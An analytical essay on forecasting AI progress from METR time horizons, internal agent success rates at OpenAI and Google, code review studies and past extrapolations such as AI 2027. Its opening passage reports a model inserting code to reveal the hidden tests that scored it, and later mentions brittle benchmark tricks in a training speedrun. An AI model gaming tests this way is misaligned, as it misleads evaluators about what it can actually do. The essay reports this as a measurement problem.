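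Cheating is harder to deal with because it leaves unclear what counts as a success. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Even the lowest estimate had an uncertainty interval of 5 to 40 hours.

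None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. The resulting interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, covers almost ten doublings, or three and a half years of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

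METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than any of these figures, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was a reasonable way to assess whether the model was dangerous, but a measurement that METR needs the trend to interpret can't also be evidence that the trend is continuing.

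## Do test results carry over to real work?

A time horizon predicts how a model will do on tasks like METR's, which differ from most jobs. Each task is self-contained and comes with full instructions, and a computer checks the result. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that in real workplaces, tasks are often connected to other tasks, goals change while people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

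*Against the METR graph* (Nathan Witkin, January 2026) quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks involve no other people or AI systems to work with or compete against. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin adds that no model in METR's original study passed more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because models in the same study improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

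METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but they may still favour AI, according to a January note by one of the METR study's main authors. Designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could leave out work that will stay hard for longer. AI companies can also train models on any task that a computer can grade. To avoid overstating what models can do in practice, METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard.

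A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for models outside METR's tasks. The same note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of completing it, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes. The note's author still doesn't know why the usual relationship between length and success failed there.

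### When people grade the code

METR has twice had people review code that automatic tests had already scored. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would predict.

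METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the average task originally took. Four submissions is a very small sample, but it shows that working code can still need a lot of repair.

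In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pieces of AI-written code and 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of repair jobs that METR had used earlier to check its trend. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human repairs, so METR treated that rate as a score of 100. A model whose repairs they approved 34 percent of the time would score 50.

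Even after this correction, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes when its code was graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. The difference is about 2.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Both horizons are rough estimates because the repair jobs cover a narrow range of lengths.

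An 11-month delay matters little to a long-range forecast unless it keeps growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that held the record at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show whether the delay is growing.

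The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each got a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code in response to review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

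### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to report how often agents succeed at work that their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

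Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

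These are real tasks, but the measurements are less direct than METR's. According to OpenAI's first report on the subject, in September, an AI system classified the outcome of each task, and the success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The human times are also estimates. Success without help is a demanding standard, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report had needed at least one human intervention.

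Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents never got better. Suppose they always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks. If researchers start by handing over only serving code and later make monitoring 39 percent of the mix, the overall success rate rises from 25 to 46 percent.

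The figures could equally understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each length band got harder. OpenAI's September report says researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, it's hard to say whether the figures overstate or understate the improvement overall.

Researchers presumably keep for themselves much of the work they expect agents to fail at, including the most open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of such work in August 2026. The team gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them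 on poor or artificial data. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents had time and money left and didn't use them to try something else, which looks different from failing because a task is too long for them.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

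*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that these internal figures undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents doing real work succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, which published similar data for a single period. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long.

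The 80 percent standard matters more to an employer than the 50 percent one, because someone has to find and repair the failures. In its January note, METR says some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. METR also warns that halving human interventions may save less than half the labour, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

Known, ordinary differences between METR's tasks and real ones are large enough to explain the 33-fold discrepancy. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates are for people who know the work well, that leaves a factor of 3.3 to explain. Holding Claude Sonnet 4.5's work to maintainers' standards cuts its time horizon about sixfold on its own. The two adjustments can't just be multiplied, because they come from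 different models and tasks.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubles every 131 days, it will reach the present benchmark-based level in 1.8 years. A forecaster could then keep METR's trend and add 1.8 years to every date. But if OpenAI's 80 percent horizon keeps growing as slowly as Naam reports for June to October, the gap will widen and no fixed delay will correct the forecasts.

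### Does the horizon on real work double as fast?

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check, though the calculation is not OpenAI's own. It treats every task in a band as having the length at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer one. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two points for each month, crosses 50 percent at about 0.85 hours in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one about every five months, which is a little slower than METR's 131 days and faster than the seven months METR first reported.

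The same curves give an 80 percent horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. So Naam can be right that the 80 percent horizon is growing slowly, even though the 50 percent horizon is growing nearly as fast as METR's.

The two horizons can grow at different rates because the curve became flatter. On METR's curve,

**80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/β)**

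where β is the steepness. It fell from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October. At the March value the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, and at the October value it is an eighth. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold, but losing half of that ratio cancelled most of the gain.

With a flatter curve, the length of a task predicts less reliably whether the agent will succeed. The curve would flatten if agents were getting very good at some kinds of work and staying poor at others. An agent that fails at most serving code may fail at a 20-minute piece of it but easily handle a day of monitoring work.

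Impossible requests have a similar effect. If 10 percent of tasks are too ambiguous for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve as flat as October's, that cuts the measured 80 percent horizon by almost two thirds, but the 50 percent horizon by less than a third. Naam adjusted upward for unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools, so these problems shouldn't account for the whole discrepancy. But the 80 percent figure depends on that adjustment being right.

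A curve through two points is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would be 28 minutes. If it had been 38 percent, the horizon would be under 7 minutes, shorter than in March. Better results on long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon because, as in METR's own measurements, one curve has to fit tasks of every length.

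The 50 percent horizon for October is much more reliable than the one for March, staying between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in both cases. Estimating the March horizon requires extending the curve well below two hours. Changing the March rate for longer tasks by three points in either direction gives a doubling time of three to eight months.

The curve may not have flattened. A single steepness of 0.83 for both months matches all four percentages to within two points, and the estimates are probably less precise than that. The table compares the two readings of the data.

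| | Different steepness each month | Same steepness in both months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, March | 51 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 50% horizon, October | 2.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 50% horizon doubles every | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, March | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% horizon, October | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 80% horizon doubles every | 19 months | 3.5 months |

In the right-hand column, work inside OpenAI follows METR's trend or slightly outpaces it, and Naam's 33-fold discrepancy is just a delay. In the left-hand column, AI is 11 years away from an 80 percent horizon of a full work week, although GPT-6 Astra already has a 50 percent horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks.

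Naam's claim about 80 percent has a better basis than these four numbers, because OpenAI has published monthly success rates for tasks of several lengths. Success rates on short tasks measure the 80 percent horizon directly, without extending a curve from tasks that take hours. But the slow growth Naam describes covers only four months at one company. Google's data cover one period, so they can't show whether the discrepancy there is growing or shrinking. Changes in which tasks researchers hand over could affect all of these rates.

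There is fairly strong evidence so far that the time horizon is much shorter on real work than the benchmarks suggest. Slower growth on real work is also plausible when the work must be reliable, but doubtful when a 50 percent success rate is enough. If the 50 percent horizon at OpenAI keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a work week in the summer of 2028 and a work year in late 2030, about two years later than on METR's trend.

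### What an agent can do with a larger budget

Agents could fall behind on real projects even when they do well on each short piece of them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 between May 2024 and April 2026. METR (2026) estimates that this took roughly 1,650 hours of human work, worth $250,000. METR also used the contest to test its expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people do equally well. The longest horizon was $3,300, little more than 1% of the value of the human work, and METR concludes that agents working alone had hardly affected progress in the contest.

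Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $3,000, a company can't get ten times the improvement by running it ten times. METR explains why with the example of picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly and cheaply, but once they are bare, more time under the tree produces very little. People work more slowly but can reach higher, so they pull ahead as the budget grows.

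The agents' behaviour in the speedrun is consistent with this. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the better agents' ideas good enough to accept, and called one of GPT-5.5's the "coolest one". But he or she also described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some of the speed-up came from brittle tricks, such as stopping part of the training just before the model reached the target.

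The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. METR estimated this at $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, based mainly on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's guesses about how long each change took.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

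METR probably underestimated the human cost, since it couldn't count all the time people spent reading, talking and thinking. A higher estimate would lengthen the horizons. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of most budgets on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR doubts, however, that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much. The Decoder reports that METR tested none of the newest models then available, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

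Unlike a time horizon, the expenditure horizon can't keep doubling forever. It exists only while agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. Once further spending on agents pays off as well as further spending on people, there is no budget at which people become the better choice. The horizon could therefore reach a few thousand dollars and then disappear, without first rising through every larger value.

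The test also leaves out people working with AI, as most researchers do. A person using AI could do better than either alone, but doesn't always. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the repair jobs in SWE-bench Verified.

### Weak links

Even if AI became superb at most parts of a job, the total output could still depend on the parts it couldn't do. Economists call these parts weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which total output Y depends on the output of each task:

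**Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so no amount of one task can replace another.

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. In a job with ten equal tasks, if AI does nine of them ten times as fast and a person still does the tenth, output rises about fivefold. If AI does the nine infinitely fast, output rises tenfold at most. People who used to do those nine tasks could raise output further by moving to the tenth, if they could do it well, but the limit would still depend on how much they could do.

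In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. By October, its agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, but this elevenfold increase had not produced a comparable increase in progress. The company's models had gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the field. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two indices use different benchmarks and much of the extra agent work was too recent to affect finished models.

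The main evidence against tight bottlenecks is the nearly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic and attributed mostly to AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis doesn't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

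Jones and Tonetti find that automation has had a large but slow effect on the economy as a whole. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. Improving machines at the tasks they already did soon added little, because the tasks that people still did limited output.

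Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call these simulations speculative, and they got their record of which tasks businesses automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT. Both simulations also base the speed of automation on past rates, so they would be much too slow if AI learned to do most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

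## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasters have been extrapolating trends to predict human-level AI since at least the 1980s, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. The earliest forecasters projected when computer speed would reach an estimate of the brain's speed.

### Computers as fast as a brain

| Forecaster | Brain's calculations per second | When computers would match it | What happened |
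|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2003 and 2020 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | a $1,000 computer around 2020 | about 560 times too slow in 2020 |
| Kevin Drum, 2013 | 10^16 | around 2025 | the fastest supercomputer in 2011, a single AI chip in 2024 |

Moravec's hardware forecast was right, if a little cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a $5.2 million supercomputer that could perform more than 10 trillion calculations per second. By 2020 a $499 games console was faster.

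Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extended a similar trend and missed badly because he had the doubling time wrong. He started from 2 billion calculations per second for $2,000 in 1997 and assumed this would double every year, which gives 23 doublings by 2020. In 2020, a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 1999 money performed roughly 36 trillion calculations per second. That is 14 doublings, or one every 20 months. At that pace, the remaining nine would take until about 2035.

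All three compared the speed of a brain with the speed of a computer, and left out how the computer would gain its abilities. The 2003 supercomputer could not hold a conversation. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 calculations. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need about 63,000 years to do that many, and one running at Drum's estimate would need 63 years. Researchers also had to invent the training methods, and people had to write the text that the models learned from.

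A more recent forecast omits the same step. Kotak, writing on the forum LessWrong after the year in which Drum's imaginary Lake Michigan filled up, expects machine intelligence to exceed humanity's by an order of magnitude within six years. At Drum's pace, computing power would double four more times in that period, but nobody knows how much intelligence a 16-fold increase in speed would add.

Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2020, allowed about nine more years for the software, and expected human-level AI in 2029. That date now looks much better than the hardware forecast, because AI companies spent billions of dollars on data centres rather than waiting for a $1,000 computer to become powerful enough.

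### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, the best AI model solved 6.9 percent of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition mathematics. Professional forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in June 2022. The odds of a correct answer had doubled nearly four times since August 2021, rather than once as the forecasters had expected.

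An explicit extrapolation did far worse. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built MATH, calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach 40 percent. Minerva had 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers to each problem. With only one answer per problem, it scored 33.6 percent. The extrapolation considered only model size, but most of the gain came from other changes.

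AI researchers surveyed about future progress have also tended to underestimate its speed, at least on intellectual tasks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The typical respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, around 2050. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90. But the respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early.

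The forecast date that gets the most attention is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It can't be marked right or wrong yet, but it has moved a great deal. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the year by which the combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though a change that large could easily be chance in so small a group.

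These answers probably don't come from a worked-out view of the trend. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after they expect machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply. Some delay between ability and use is reasonable, but 69 years is hard to explain when the machines are also cheaper. The wording of the question alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

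### METR's 2025 trend and the models that followed

METR's trend allows a cleaner test because METR published a rate and then kept measuring the same quantity. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249. It also reported 104 days for models from 2024 alone, but METR thought there was too little recent data for a robust extrapolation.

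The table extrapolates at both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent time horizon, which was 59 minutes in February 2025, to the release dates of later models. All figures are in hours.

| Model | Released | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
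| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 | 9.9 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.7 | 14.8 | 16 or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 6 | about 43 | about 40 |

The 212-day trend held until late 2025. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result an on-trend improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with twice the forecast horizon, although its confidence interval, from under 2 hours to 21, still included the forecast. By February 2026 the trend had clearly failed. The low end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and even the fastest growth rate in the 2025 paper's interval gives only 4. At 212 days per doubling, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in the spring of 2027, about 14 months after it did.

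METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, but this explains only part of the forecast's error. The starting point barely changed, since METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes on the new tasks. The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent. If it raised Claude Opus 4.6's by the same percentage, it accounts for about a third of the two doublings by which the forecast was too low.

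The forecast for more reliable work was too low by a similar factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. On the long-run trend, this would have grown to 56 minutes by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, but that model's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours. Early in 2026, readers discussing *METR Time Horizons* had suspected that measurement noise was inflating the 50 percent horizons, because the 80 percent horizons were still growing at roughly the old pace. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon makes that explanation less likely.

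The 104-day trend closely matched growth in the nine months after the paper. Horizons grew about sixfold in that time, according to METR, as quoted by PulseAugur. A doubling time of 104 days gives 6.2-fold growth over nine months, while 212 days gives 2.5-fold. In March 2025, though, a careful reader had good reason to prefer the 212-day trend, which was based on six years of data. By September 2026 the two forecasts differed by a factor of seven.

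The choice of rate matters much less over a short range. On 7 April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos, Donahue predicted a horizon of 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, based on the relationship between models' benchmark scores and their horizons. A month later, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, and its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

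Two weeks after METR published its trend, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, automated coding would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in early 2028.

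| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, and weighting all 15 equally gives a median of 84 percent of the predicted pace. For time horizons, the grade also depends on the version of the forecast. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on the chart first published with the scenario, but that chart contained an error. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a central forecast from the underlying model.

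Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench by the end of the year, but it scored 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The scenario's authors then moved their forecasts later, and then earlier again, within a year. At the end of December 2025 they released a model that predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The table shows their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

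| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster growth in the time horizons METR measures. But Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an automated coder from an 80 percent horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly a third of the change.

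By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that it needed to reach 20, and that the part above 1 would double every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4. Starting from 1.2 would add almost a year to the forecast.

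### Ahead of schedule or far behind

In November 2026, people who had read much of the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. Naam used data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

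Both can be right, because one is about the speed of progress and the other is about what an agent can finish alone. Suppose AI does half of a researcher's work in fifteen-minute pieces, and the researcher can check each piece in almost no time. The research then goes about twice as fast, even though no agent can be trusted with a day's work. Anthropic's staff told METR something similar, that AI mostly helped researchers and seldom worked independently.

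AI 2027 assumed that research would speed up because agents could take on longer and longer projects. If most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting researchers instead, a speed-up ahead of the forecast is weaker evidence about when AI will replace them. But faster research should also bring agents that can do the long projects sooner. Even a 100-fold shortfall in time horizon would close in 2.4 years at METR's doubling time of 131 days, provided that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, which Naam disputes.

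The comparison also mixes data from different companies. The speed-up comes from Anthropic's index of easily checked tasks, and the task lengths come from OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long a task its agents can reliably finish.

The "ahead" verdict has another weakness. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Such a surprise is a reason to distrust the old dates and to be wary of new ones that rest largely on a single, heavily censored report. Zvi thinks anyone surprised by the report should have changed their forecast sooner.

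### An extrapolation that has to fail

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in early 2026. In *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Twyman relays a calculation by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that growth over five months was equivalent to 85-fold a year, and that if it continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal world output in early 2028. The arithmetic is correct, since revenue was running at about $30 billion a year in April and world output is about $120 trillion, a 4,000-fold gap that would close in 1.9 years at that rate. Twyman also gives a rate of 17-fold a year for the latest three months, which would move the date to early 2029.

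Neither can happen, since customers have to pay Anthropic out of what they earn. The revenue figures fit an exponential well, and we can reject the forecast only because we know what revenue is and where it comes from. Wiblin, too, gave the date as an example of why naive extrapolation fails.

Extrapolating revenue growth sometimes works. AI 2027 forecast OpenAI's revenue less than a year ahead and came within about 10 percent of the actual figure. Anthropic's revenue could grow severalfold more without approaching any obvious limit, so extending its growth curve may be a fair guide to the next few months but useless for 2028.

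### Where the method has worked

The forecasts that did well mostly predicted the same quantity they had measured. Moravec's hardware forecast worked over 32 years because it extrapolated computing power per dollar from its own past trend, and the chip industry kept investing more. Predicting human-level intelligence also required knowing how intelligence depends on computing power, which nobody had measured. *AI 2027* has had the most difficulty with the same kind of step, from the length of tasks AI can do to the point at which it replaces researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured how scores rose with model size, but they assumed that developers would change nothing else.

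Forecasting over a short period also helps, because an error in the doubling time has less time to grow. The forecasts from METR's two rates differed by a factor of 1.7 for GPT-5, less than six months after the starting point, and by a factor of seven for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had to choose between these two plausible rates could probably still make a useful forecast for GPT-5, but only a vague one for GPT-6 Astra.

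However, Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against. The recent ones overlap heavily, because METR's trend, Donahue's prediction and the grades for *AI 2027* all concern models from a handful of companies over about 18 months. Those companies increased their spending very quickly throughout that period, so none of these successes shows how well extrapolation works when spending stops growing.

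The usual forecast for software requires only slightly more doublings than the one that has just succeeded. The time horizon doubled 5.3 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, and it would have to double another 5.6 times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. At the headline rate METR reported in March 2025, the first 5.3 doublings would have taken until the spring of 2028, but they took 19 months.
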